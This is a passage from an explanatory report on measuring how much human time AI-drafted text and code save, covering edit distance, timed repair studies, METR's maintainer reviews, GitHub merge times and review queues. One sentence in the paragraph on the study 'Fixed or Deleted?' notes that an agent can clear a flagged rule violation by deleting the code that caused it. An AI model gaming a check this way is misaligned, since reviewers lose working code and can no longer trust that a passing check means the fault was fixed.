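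The evidence for code is thinner. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, showed 49 programmers AI solutions to short Python problems and asked how much effort each would take to fix. Similarity to a handwritten solution correlated at 0.48 with the programmers' ratings of how easy the code was to fix, while passing the tests correlated at 0.62. Programmers rated 42% of the solutions that failed the tests as at least somewhat useful. But the similarity measure compares the draft with someone else's solution, the same weakness that human-targeted edit rate was meant to remove. The researchers also picked many problems on which the two measures disagreed, and nobody fixed the code. Liang and colleagues have edits from real projects, but they did not compare edit distance with working time.

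### Reading time

Two hospital studies suggest why fewer edits may save little time. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies at a Dutch hospital where doctors could start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. When doctors kept a substantial part of the draft, they spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 from a blank page, but they spent 53 seconds reading before they began, compared with 34. The total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The replies based on drafts were also longer, and because doctors chose when to use a draft, the two groups of messages may differ.

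*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) found that clinicians in an emergency-department network typed 722 fewer characters per note when an AI system drafted it. Typing that much at 40 words a minute takes more than three and a half minutes, yet the clinicians spent only 22 seconds less on active editing. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes with and without AI drafts, editing time did not differ significantly between the two.

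### Tiny repairs and full rewrites

Edit distance is least accurate at the two ends of the scale. A loop that runs one time too few may need only `<` changed to `<=`, an edit distance of 1, but a programmer can spend three hours finding the error. Correcting 273 K to 298 K takes two keystrokes, but as Fang and colleagues point out, the editor first has to suspect the number and then check it against laboratory records. Most of the time in these cases goes to review (R), and edit distance can at best estimate fix-up time (F).

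A small distance can also mean that nobody checked the draft carefully. If the chemist never notices the wrong temperature, the distance is zero and the draft appears perfect.

A person may also rewrite a good draft because they prefer their own style. Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, asked 72 people to summarise news articles or Reddit posts, and gave two-thirds of them a summary to start from. The quality of that summary was not strongly related to how much they changed it. Some people edited heavily regardless of which summary they received, and one explained, "I just did it my way."

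Doctors vary at least as much. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) found that doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-drafted notes, but the averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty accounts for some of this variation, since the median was 8% in family practice and 34% in ear, nose and throat medicine.

Edits for style can serve a practical purpose. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), clinicians said they cut repetition and replaced casual wording so that colleagues could use the notes. If the standard requires a concise, professional note, this editing counts toward F. Changes beyond the standard don't count toward F, although they still take the user's time.

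Instructions also affect how much people change. Zouhar and colleagues gave two groups raw output from the same system. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited versions' similarity to the original was 0.80 for the group told to bring it up to normal professional quality and 0.92 for the group told to fix only true errors. A company could therefore make its drafts appear better by rewording its guidelines.

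Discarded drafts also make edit distance misleading. Liang and colleagues found that developers tended either to keep AI code almost whole or to delete it completely, and that they abandoned 31% of completions within 15 minutes. Deleting a 500-character function gives a distance of 500 and takes a second, but the developer still has to write the function. If half of all drafts are kept unchanged and the other half are deleted, the average distance is 50%, even though no draft was half changed. It is better to report the share of discarded drafts separately and calculate edit distance only for the rest.

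### Characters, words, structure and meaning

Edit distance depends on the unit counted. For code, one option is to count the parts of the syntax tree that someone adds, removes or relabels. The tree represents a program's structure and ignores its layout, so an edit that changes only the layout can have a distance of hundreds when measured in characters and zero when measured on the tree.

| Change to the code | Characters | Words and symbols | Syntax tree |
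|---|---|---|---|
| Changing `<` to `<=` once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Indenting 200 lines by two more spaces | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Renaming `n` to `count` in 30 places | 120 | 30 | 30, or 0 if the measure ignores names |
| Moving a 200-character function | Up to 400 | 1 if the measure counts moves | 1 if the measure counts moves |

The last three changes take a few seconds each in a modern editor, but the first may take hours. Running a formatter on both versions before comparing them removes most differences in layout. A tree distance helps with code that people reorganise, but correcting a wrong operator still counts as a distance of 1.

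In prose, character distance works reasonably well for small corrections that people type by hand. It overstates the work of moving a paragraph, so a count of word edits that includes moves, or a compression distance, is better for reorganised text.

Distances based on meaning account for sentences that share few words but mean the same thing. BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of words in context, and CodeBERTScore does the same for code. These scores can miss small but serious errors. Fang and colleagues give the example of a draft in which a model's growth causes an improvement, when in the correct sentence the improvement "enables" the model to grow. The two sentences score as similar because they mention the same things. Knowledge-aware distance would count this correction as a large edit, but it relies on a language model to estimate what people find difficult.

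### Turning distance into minutes

Edit distance can stand in for time when the drafts are of one kind, the faults are easy to see, and the same people work to the same standard with the same tools. Even then, someone has to time a sample first. One way to do this is:

1. Pick drafts at random, including some that people accept unchanged, and set aside those they discard.
2. Record working time from opening the draft to reaching the required standard, with reading and searching logged separately from fixing if possible.
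3. Have a second person mark which edits the standard required.
4. Fit a line that predicts time from the number of edits, and add the length of the draft and the identity of the editor if they improve the predictions.
5. Test the line on timed drafts that played no part in fitting it.

Suppose a team finds that reviewing and fixing a draft takes 5 minutes plus 0.4 minutes per word edit. A draft with 12 edits takes 9.8 minutes, and one with no edits still takes five minutes to read. If a new model halves the average number of edits from 40 to 20, the predicted time falls by only 38%, from 21 minutes to 13.

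Predictions for a single draft will often be far off, as they were for Vadehra and colleagues. Averages are more reliable because random errors partly cancel out. With errors of the size they found, the average over 400 sentences would be off by only a second or two. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, however. If a new model makes fewer spelling mistakes but its remaining errors are harder to spot, each edit will take longer and the old line will underestimate the time. The team therefore needs a new timed sample whenever the model, the editors or the instructions change.

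## Time to fix: how long a draft takes to reach the required standard

A fix-up study times repairs directly instead of predicting the time from edits. People bring drafts up to the required standard while a colleague or a program records how long the work takes. Such studies are slow and expensive. The two best-known attempts, both by METR, relied on estimates and ratings instead of timing the repairs.

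### How to run a fix-up study

1. Pick tasks at random from work that people need done, and take one draft per task without looking at its quality. Keep the drafts that fail automatic tests, since some may need only a small repair.
2. Write down the required standard before anyone reads a draft, and mark which conditions are compulsory.
3. Add human-made work on the same tasks as a control. Reviewers will find faults in that too, and the researchers need to know how many.
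4. Hide the source of each piece of work, and remove obvious clues such as an agent's leftover debugging files.
5. Use reviewers who would normally do this work, and show each of them a task only once, because a second solution to the same problem is quicker to check.
6. Time review and repair separately.
7. Decide in advance when a reviewer may give up on a draft.
8. Ask someone else to check the finished work against the standard, again without knowing its source. If it falls short, send it back and add the extra time.

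Writing the standard can take longer than the repairs. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark for which maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's main code, spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers divided their conditions into blockers, which would stop them merging a change, and non-blockers, such as readability. They then looked for loopholes by trying to write a bad solution that met the standard and a good one that didn't.

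In one of these tasks, an agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocker, and any change that fails a blocker scores zero. A maintainer could probably fix it in a few minutes.

Review time and repair time are hard to separate because people find new faults while fixing old ones. A timer with one button for checking and another for changing handles this better than timing review and repair as two consecutive stages. Software can also record the time automatically. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) tracked 13 authors working on an AI-assisted climate report, with a 900-second inactivity timeout. The log could still include some idle time, and it did not capture proofreading done outside the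 tool.

A rule might let reviewers abandon a draft once they expect the remaining repairs to take longer than starting again, but the time they have already spent still counts. Suppose reviewers have drafts for ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. They repair eight of the drafts in 20 minutes each, abandon the other two after 40 minutes each, and do those two tasks by hand. The average time per task is (8 × 20 + 2 × 100)/10, or 36 minutes, compared with 20 minutes if the abandoned drafts are left out.

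Reviewers who give up on a draft should also record why, since the draft isn't always at fault. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents and found a clear fault by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplicating other work or going inactive, and the rest had no visible reason.

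### METR's 2025 repair estimates

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* estimated how far one agent's changes were from being ready to merge. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 issues, which are requests for a fix or a new feature. Fifteen came from stdlib, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Human maintainers had already completed the same issues in 20 minutes to four hours each, averaging 1.3 hours. The researchers ran the agent's code against tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions and that the agent never saw. The code passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

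The researchers then picked one attempt per issue at random and had time to review 15 of them. They looked for five kinds of problem and counted an attempt as ready to merge only if it had none. None of the 15 qualified, including the four that passed the tests.

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
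| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of the five problems, and a fifth had all five. Changes that passed the tests had documentation and formatting problems about as often as those that failed, although four changes are too few for a firm comparison.

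The researchers estimated how long a person would need to make each change ready to merge. The estimates averaged 42 minutes across all fifteen changes. The four that passed the tests averaged 26 minutes, so the other eleven averaged about 48. None of the estimates for those four was below 15 minutes.

A draft that passed the tests could take longer to fix than one that failed. In one Hypothesis task, the agent's code failed two tests because it ignored settings that users had registered themselves. The human version handles those settings in a few extra lines, and the researchers estimated that the whole repair, including adding the missing tests and documentation, would take 20 minutes. In a stdlib task, the agent's core code worked, but they estimated that it would take 30 minutes to add more tests and documentation and fix the formatting.

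METR describes these estimates as very rough. The estimators were not the original authors, and they compared each draft with the finished human solution. This made faults easier to spot than they would be for an ordinary user, but the estimators' unfamiliarity with the projects may have pushed the estimates in the other direction.

The samples are also very small. If one of the four passing changes had needed an extra hour, their average would have been 41 minutes instead of 26. None of the 15 changes was ready to merge, but the true rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Both projects have strict standards, and the model dates from early 2025, when AI tools still slowed experienced developers down. More recent models speed them up materially, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

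### Why the saving isn't 52 minutes

Subtracting 26 minutes from 1.3 hours (78 minutes) leaves 52 minutes. The net saving is smaller, because the net-saving formula also subtracts the time spent instructing the agent and reviewing its work (D + R).

It also relies on tests that humans wrote alongside their own solutions. A user starting with only the issue and an agent wouldn't have those tests to pick out the four better drafts. For that user, the relevant repair time is the 42-minute average, which leaves 36 minutes for D + R. If the instructions took 10 minutes and the review 30, using the draft would take four minutes longer than working without it.

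The two figures also cover different tasks. The 78 minutes is an average over all 18 issues, while the 26 minutes covers only the four on which the agent passed the tests, and those may have been mostly short ones. If those four averaged 45 minutes by hand, the draft would save only 19 minutes, before subtracting the time for instruction and review. The 78 minutes may also include some work done with AI, since it comes from METR's randomised trial, which allowed AI on some issues.

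### METR's 2026 study with maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which maintainers reviewed the changes. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with solutions graded by automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. METR did not tell them the source of any change, though they may have recognised some of the human-written ones or guessed which were AI-written from the style of the code.

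The maintainers followed their usual practice, except that they could not run the project's automatic checks and they ignored missing tests. This made the standard easier to meet than the one in the 2025 study. They reviewed only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the others as rejected. METR also checked failing changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of those issues. Counting failures as rejections is therefore reasonable for estimating merge rates, but a study of how long drafts take to fix would need to include the failing ones.

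Adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

METR adjusted the merge rates because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which their projects had once accepted. It divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores stayed the same because every human change passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

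Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer if maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones. If they also accept some bad ones, the result is too high. Let m be the observed merge rate, g the true share of good changes, and f the share of bad changes that maintainers accept by mistake. Then

m = 0.68g + f(1 − g), so **g = (m − f)/(0.68 − f).**

With m = 34% and f = 10%, g is 41% instead of 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% range is about 55% to 81%, so even with f = 0, the adjusted rate in this example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

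A merge decision also doesn't show how much repair a rejected draft needs. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, such as a fault in the core function, damage to other code or poor code quality. Correcting a badly named variable takes seconds, but fixing a wrong approach may mean starting again.

On its review form, METR asked maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write the change from scratch. The answers would supply R and B for nearly 300 drafts, from people who know the code well, but METR's write-up gives no results for either. The form did not cover repair time, so even those answers would not be enough to calculate a net saving.

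### Progress ratings as a cheap substitute

The form did ask for something close to repair time. Maintainers rated each change from 0 to 100% according to how far it had progressed towards a version they could merge. A rating is much cheaper than a timed repair. If p is the rating, the obvious conversion is

F ≈ (1 − p)B.

A change rated 80% on a 60-minute task would then need 12 minutes of repair.

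The human controls give this some support. Their average rating was about 90%, and 85% of them scored at least 80%, but maintainers accepted only 68%. Maintainers therefore rejected at least 17% of the human changes even though they rated them nearly finished. A merge rate doesn't distinguish these changes from rejected ones that need much more work.

For AI changes, METR published only the share rated above 80%, which led to much the same conclusion as the merge decisions. But this cut-off loses most of the information about repair, because changes rated 20% and 75% both fall below it. The average rating or the full distribution would be more useful.

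Neither METR study can test the conversion, because the first estimated repair times without collecting ratings and the second collected ratings without repair times. The conversion is also doubtful for three reasons. One hidden fault can take an hour to find in a change that looks 95% complete, which is a problem for edit distance too. Some reviewers may judge progress by the amount of correct code and others by the work remaining. The rating also leaves out review time.

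A team could test the conversion by collecting ratings and baseline estimates for 50 drafts, timing the repairs, and comparing the actual times with (1 − p)B. It could also ask reviewers to guess the repair time in minutes, which is just as quick and doesn't require anyone to decide what a rating of 80% means.

The FrontierCode score is a worse substitute. It is a weighted total of the conditions a change meets, but it drops to zero if the change fails any blocker. So Claude Opus 4.8's score of 34.3% on the benchmark's main set of 100 tasks does not mean it did 34.3% of the work.

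### When people send the draft back

METR does not treat the low merge rates as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The 2025 study similarly says that a person might correct some faults by telling the agent, for example, that it forgot the documentation.

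*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared 567 pull requests made with an agent to 567 made by people. Among those that merged, 45.1% of the agent's and 41.5% of the human ones were changed after the first submission, with a median of two extra commits in both groups. Nearly half of the agent's revised pull requests needed bug fixes, 29% needed documentation changes, 27% restructuring and 23% style corrections. The similar number of commits doesn't mean the repairs took similar amounts of time, because a commit can take a minute or a day.

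Few studies have recorded repair times for both work done with AI and comparable work done without it. Lijo found such times in the data from METR's randomised trial, where developers recorded how long they spent fixing each change after a colleague reviewed it. Across 230 issues, they spent an average of 14.9 minutes when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and the figures exclude repairs that developers made before asking for a review.

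Several recent studies recorded who made the repairs. Peralta and colleagues found signs of reviewer influence in 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests. This is lower than the 45.1% above, partly because they did not count revisions with no visible link to a reviewer. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how 56 people used agents while developing an AI model, and reports that 56.5% of the agents' main outputs needed substantive revision. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed agents' pull requests for 30 days after merging and identified 263 cases in which a later pull request fixed an earlier one.

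| Study | Repairs counted | By an agent | By a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 56 merged changes with visible reviewer involvement | 50% | 50% |
| *Atria Dawn* | 354 substantively revised outputs | 75.4% | 19.2% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 263 fixes after merging | 72.6% | 27.4% |

In the first two rows, the agent's repairs followed human feedback. In the third row, the agent that had made the original change produced 69.6% of the fixes, and a different agent or bot produced 3.0%.

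These shares don't measure human time, because a person may spend an hour diagnosing a fault that an agent then fixes in a minute. In *Atria Dawn*, participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. People supplied missing context or clarified the requirements in 35.2% of cases, and diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%. They edited part of the work in only 3.2% and took over the work in 0.7%. A measure based on human edits would miss most of this help.

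According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), instructions to agents made up 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 1.6% of their comments on human pull requests.

Some repairs need no human feedback. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a program checked agents' changes for rule violations and returned its findings to the agent. This raised the average number of steps for Claude Fable 5.1 from 22 to 34 and the cost per change from $0.91 to $1.73. Depending on the model, 13% to 42% of the extra cost went on checking for deletions, because an agent can also clear a violation by removing the code that caused it. A study of human effort should report such costs in money, separately from the minutes people spend.

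### Counting human time across rounds

When an agent makes the repairs, a study has to time every round of feedback. Let R₀ be the time for the first review, Pᵢ the time to write feedback in round i, Rᵢ the time to check the result, and E any final editing by hand. Then

**total human time = D + R₀ + Σ(Pᵢ + Rᵢ) + E.**

The feedback and the hand edits count as fix-up time, and all the checking counts as review time. For example, a programmer might go through these steps after receiving a draft:

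| Step | Human review | Human fix-up | Agent running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the draft | 12 min | – | – |
| Describe three faults | – | 3 min | – |
| Agent revises | – | – | 20 min |
| Check the revision | 6 min | – | – |
| Describe a remaining fault | – | 2 min | – |
| Agent revises again | – | – | 10 min |
| Check again | 4 min | – | – |
| Correct one line by hand | – | 1 min | – |
| Total | 22 min | 6 min | 30 min |

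The programmer spends 28 minutes, not counting the original instructions. The agent's 30 minutes count only if the programmer waits for it. If the programmer does something else meanwhile and then needs a few minutes to remember what the change was for, those minutes count as review time. An edit log would show one corrected line. If the programmer could have made all the repairs by hand in 15 minutes after the first reading, the total would have been 27 minutes, so handing the repairs to the agent saved no time.

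A simple model gives a rule for choosing. Suppose that each round takes P + R minutes of human time and has the same chance, s, of producing an acceptable draft. The expected number of rounds is 1/s, so sending the draft back takes less human time when

(P + R)/s < F,

where F is the time needed to make the repairs by hand. With P = 3 and R = 5, the expected time is 10 minutes if s is 80% and 20 minutes if s is 40%. Someone who could fix the draft in 15 minutes should send it back in the first case and repair it by hand in the second.

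s probably varies from round to round. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that agents' pull requests moved towards merging when reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent made targeted revisions, while extra rounds alone had little effect. A fix-up study therefore needs a limit on rounds, perhaps three, after which the reviewer repairs the draft by hand or abandons it.

Review rounds are easier to count than minutes, but the count only partly shows how much time people spent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra human time could be more or less than 11.8%, depending on how long each round took.

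The total should include the time of everyone who works on the draft, since the person who requests it often passes it to someone else to check. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a survey in which 55% of 299 respondents said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, spending a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. The survey's question about time saved covered only respondents' own use of AI, so these hours did not reduce the reported savings. If a developer saves 30 minutes by sending out a draft after a quick look, and two colleagues each spend 20 minutes finding its faults, the team has lost 10 minutes.

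## Time to merge: how long a change waits before it is adopted

Few teams time their reviewers, but GitHub automatically records when each pull request is opened and merged. Time to merge is therefore available for hundreds of thousands of agent-written changes, though most of that time may pass without anyone looking at the code.

### Where the time goes

Between opening and merging, a pull request waits for a reviewer, who then reads it. Automated tests run, the author or an agent revises the code, and someone gives final approval. Here are two invented changes, one open for two days and one merged within an hour:

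| Stage | Change A: elapsed | Change A: attention | Change B: elapsed | Change B: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 1 h | 0 | During review | 0 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 27 h | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active review | 12 min | 12 min | 35 min | 35 min |
| Revision | 4 h 48 min | 5 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Final approval | 15 h | 3 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Total | 48 h | 20 min | 1 h | 60 min |

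Change A took 48 times as long to merge but used a third of the attention.

Researchers can work out some of these stages from time stamps. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided the time at a mid-sized software company into coding (before the pull request opens), pickup (from opening to the first human review) and review (from then until someone merges or closes it). They ignored reviews by bots, because a bot can respond within seconds, and a long wait for a person would then count as review time. Bots wrote about half of all comments at this company, so counting those comments would also overstate the human effort, a problem that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes more generally.

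A pull request may not be ready for review when it opens. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial-technology startup, notes that the time from opening to first approval includes some of the time spent writing the code. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) found in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* that GitHub's Copilot agent kept working for a median of 13 minutes after opening a pull request. Time to merge can also leave out review that happens before the pull request opens. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the developer's own account, as Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, so the developer may already have read the code.

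Time stamps also can't separate active review from the gaps between comments.

### Changes that never merge

Only merged pull requests have a time to merge. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, 71.5% had merged, 21.6% had closed without merging and 6.9% were still open, so an average time to merge leaves out more than a quarter of them.

Average time to merge leaves out rejected changes, so it can make a worse tool look faster. Suppose two tools each attempt the same ten changes, five easy and five hard. With both tools, the easy changes merge after 2 hours. Tool X's hard changes merge after 20 hours, while reviewers reject Tool Y's hard changes after 20 hours. The average time to merge is 11 hours for X and 2 hours for Y. If people spend 10 minutes on each easy change and 40 on each hard one, each tool takes 250 minutes of their time, or 25 minutes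 per merged change for X and 50 for Y. A team should therefore report the merge rate and the time spent on rejected changes alongside the average.

A Kaplan–Meier curve, the usual kind of time-to-event curve, keeps open changes in the analysis and shows the share of pull requests still unmerged at each age. Suppose four of ten pull requests merge on their first day, leaving 60% unmerged. Two of the other six are only a day old when data collection ends, so they drop out of the calculation after that. If one of the remaining four merges on its second day, the share still unmerged is 0.6 × 3/4, or 45%.

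Rejected changes, by contrast, should stay in the count as permanently unmerged. If reviewers had rejected those two pull requests, removing them would imply that they could still merge at the same rate as the open ones. If they stay in, one of six merges on the second day, and the unmerged share is 0.6 × 5/6, or 50%.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studies GitHub's AI reviewer using such curves and hazard ratios, which compare how likely a still-open pull request is to merge at any given moment. Bot-submitted pull requests that went through the AI reviewer had a ratio of 0.785, meaning they were about a fifth less likely to merge at any given moment than those in the comparison group.

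Comparisons between agents and people also need the same cut-off date for both. Russo's data on agents ended in July 2025, but the matching human data came from June 2026. About 8% of the human pull requests with a recorded outcome reached that outcome only after the agent data ended, so Russo counted them as still open.

### Agent-written pull requests in 2025

Li and colleagues collected 7,122 agent-written pull requests from projects with more than 500 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and about 6,600 human ones from the same group of projects. These were the outcomes by 22 June 2025:

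| Author | Merged | Median time to merge | Rejected | Median time to rejection | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.8% | 3.9 h | 16.1% | 27.6 h | 7.1% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 h | 21.3% | 2.4 h | 13.4% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 h | 32.7% | 1.8 h | 14.8% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 h | 21.5% | 1.1 h | 27.1% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 h | 48.4% | 93.9 h | 2.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 h | 32.1% | 4.6 h | 29.7% |

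Every agent had a lower merge rate than people did, but Codex's successful changes merged in a median of 18 minutes. That median is low partly because Codex launched on 16 May, too late for a change that needed six weeks to merge to appear in the table as merged. Nearly a third of Copilot's pull requests were still open, so its final merge rate could have been much higher than 38%.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) extended the data to August 2025 and lowered the threshold to 100 stars, which gave the 33,596 pull requests mentioned above. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) broke these down by agent. The merge rate was 82.6% for Codex, 65.2% for Cursor, 59.0% for Claude Code, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for Copilot. Codex supplied almost two-thirds of the sample, and without it the overall merge rate falls from 71.5% to 51%.

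A later sample has a higher merge rate than the earlier data, mostly because it leaves out pull requests that were still open. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, followed popular Python projects until November 2025 and found that 7,293 of 9,428 closed agent-written pull requests had merged, or 77.4%. Leaving out the open pull requests in the earlier data raises its merge rate from 71.5% to 76.8%.

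None of these pull requests is newer than November 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then.

### What else affects merge rates and speed

Agents often get easier tasks. Ehsani and colleagues found that 84% of agents' documentation changes merged, compared with 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. Suppose two tools have these merge rates for documentation and bug fixes. If documentation makes up 80% of one tool's work and 20% of the other's, and the rest is bug fixes, their overall merge rates will be 80% and 68%, although neither tool is better at either task. In Li and colleagues' data, documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests and 7.8% of people's.

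Unmerged pull requests also tended to change more lines and files than merged ones, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis that found larger changes less likely to merge for every agent it covered. Agent-written changes are sometimes larger than human ones. In Russo's comparison, agents and humans both changed a median of three files, but agents changed more lines. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median was 66 lines for changes labelled as AI-written and 41 for the others.

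Some merges are fast because there is little or no review. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones were merged by the account that submitted them. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Merged agent pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Merges within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, made up 9.6% of agents' resolved pull requests and 2.9% of people's. Some of these may be automatic, since the records don't show whether a person or a bot did the merging.

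Human pull requests often lack a recorded review too. Li and colleagues found no review on 75.3% of them, compared with 58.2% of agent pull requests.

Waiting time also depends heavily on the project. Russo estimated that differences between projects explained about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve, after accounting for the agent and measurable features of the change and project. A typical wait was several hours, but in a project one standard deviation slower than average it was about 2.8 times as long for agents and 2.2 times as long for people. Comparisons between tools should therefore use similar tasks within the same projects.

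A randomised trial can balance tasks and projects between groups. GitHub's *Research*, a 2024 post about a trial at the consulting firm Accenture, reports that developers with access to Copilot opened 8.69% more pull requests and had a 15% higher merge rate. If both figures are relative increases, merged changes rose by about 25%. GitHub also reports 84% more successful builds (automated runs that compile and test the code).

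This evidence comes from the vendor and mostly concerns code completion, not agents. The post gives no sample size or margin of error for these results. Merge rate, which GitHub calls an "excellent measure of code quality", can also rise because reviewers check less carefully. The post doesn't report how long authors or reviewers worked, so readers can't calculate a net time saving from the trial's results.

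### Faster drafting and longer queues

When AI speeds up drafting, reviewers may get more work than they can handle. Suppose a change takes an author 60 minutes and a reviewer 10. With AI, the author needs 30 minutes, but the reviewer needs 25 because the code is less familiar. Each change now takes 55 minutes of human time instead of 70. If the author uses the saved half hour to make a second change, the reviewer's work rises from 10 minutes to 50.

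A small increase in submissions can also cause a large increase in waiting. In a simple queueing model, changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day, and one reviewer can handle an average of μ per day, with random variation in how long each takes. The average time from arrival to the end of review is

W = 1/(μ − λ).

If the reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive, W, the time a change spends waiting and in review, is half a day. If 9.5 arrive, W is two days. A 19% rise in submissions therefore makes W four times as long, although each change needs the same amount of attention. If 10 or more arrive each day, the queue keeps growing.

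He et al. saw the effects of overload at the company they studied. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

Compared with other pull requests from the same author and month, and adjusting for size, AI-labelled pull requests waited about 15% longer for a first human review and then took 20% longer to merge or close. They went through about the same number of review rounds. The comparison is not randomised, so the AI-labelled changes may have been harder in ways that the adjustment missed.

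The company's slowest changes later merged faster, largely because more of them skipped careful review, so overall time to merge overstated the recovery. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure then fell. For changes that received written comments from a human reviewer, the figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume. The share of pull requests with such comments fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

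Surveys suggest that this problem is common. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. AI review doesn't necessarily solve it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no link at a large multinational company between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up.

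### When waiting has a cost

Elapsed time matters in itself when other people are waiting for the change. If three colleagues can't continue without it and have nothing else useful to do, a one-hour delay wastes three hours of working time. They lose very little time if they can easily switch to other tasks.

Waiting can also create repair work, because other people keep changing the same project. Russo cites a replay of several thousand agent-written pull requests in which about 31% conflicted with the current version of the code, so someone would have had to reconcile the two before merging.

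For an urgent repair, such as to a security hole or a broken payment page, the harm done before it is merged may matter far more than the developers' time. A draft that gets the repair merged a day sooner can be worth using even if it saves no work.

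## Retained code: how much survives after it is adopted

If a colleague has to rewrite code two weeks after it merges, the team loses some of the time the draft saved. Researchers look for this rework by measuring retention, or how much of the adopted code stays unchanged. This section measures retention from the merge. Copilot's logs cover only the ten minutes after someone accepts a suggestion, and Baumann and colleagues followed agents' code only as far as the commit.

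### GitClear's churn reports

The concern that AI code doesn't last comes largely from GitClear, which sells code-analysis software. In *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) measured *churn*, the share of changed lines that developers revert or substantially revise within two weeks of writing them. Across 153 million changed lines, churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023. They projected 7.1% for 2024 by having GPT-4 fit a curve to the earlier years.

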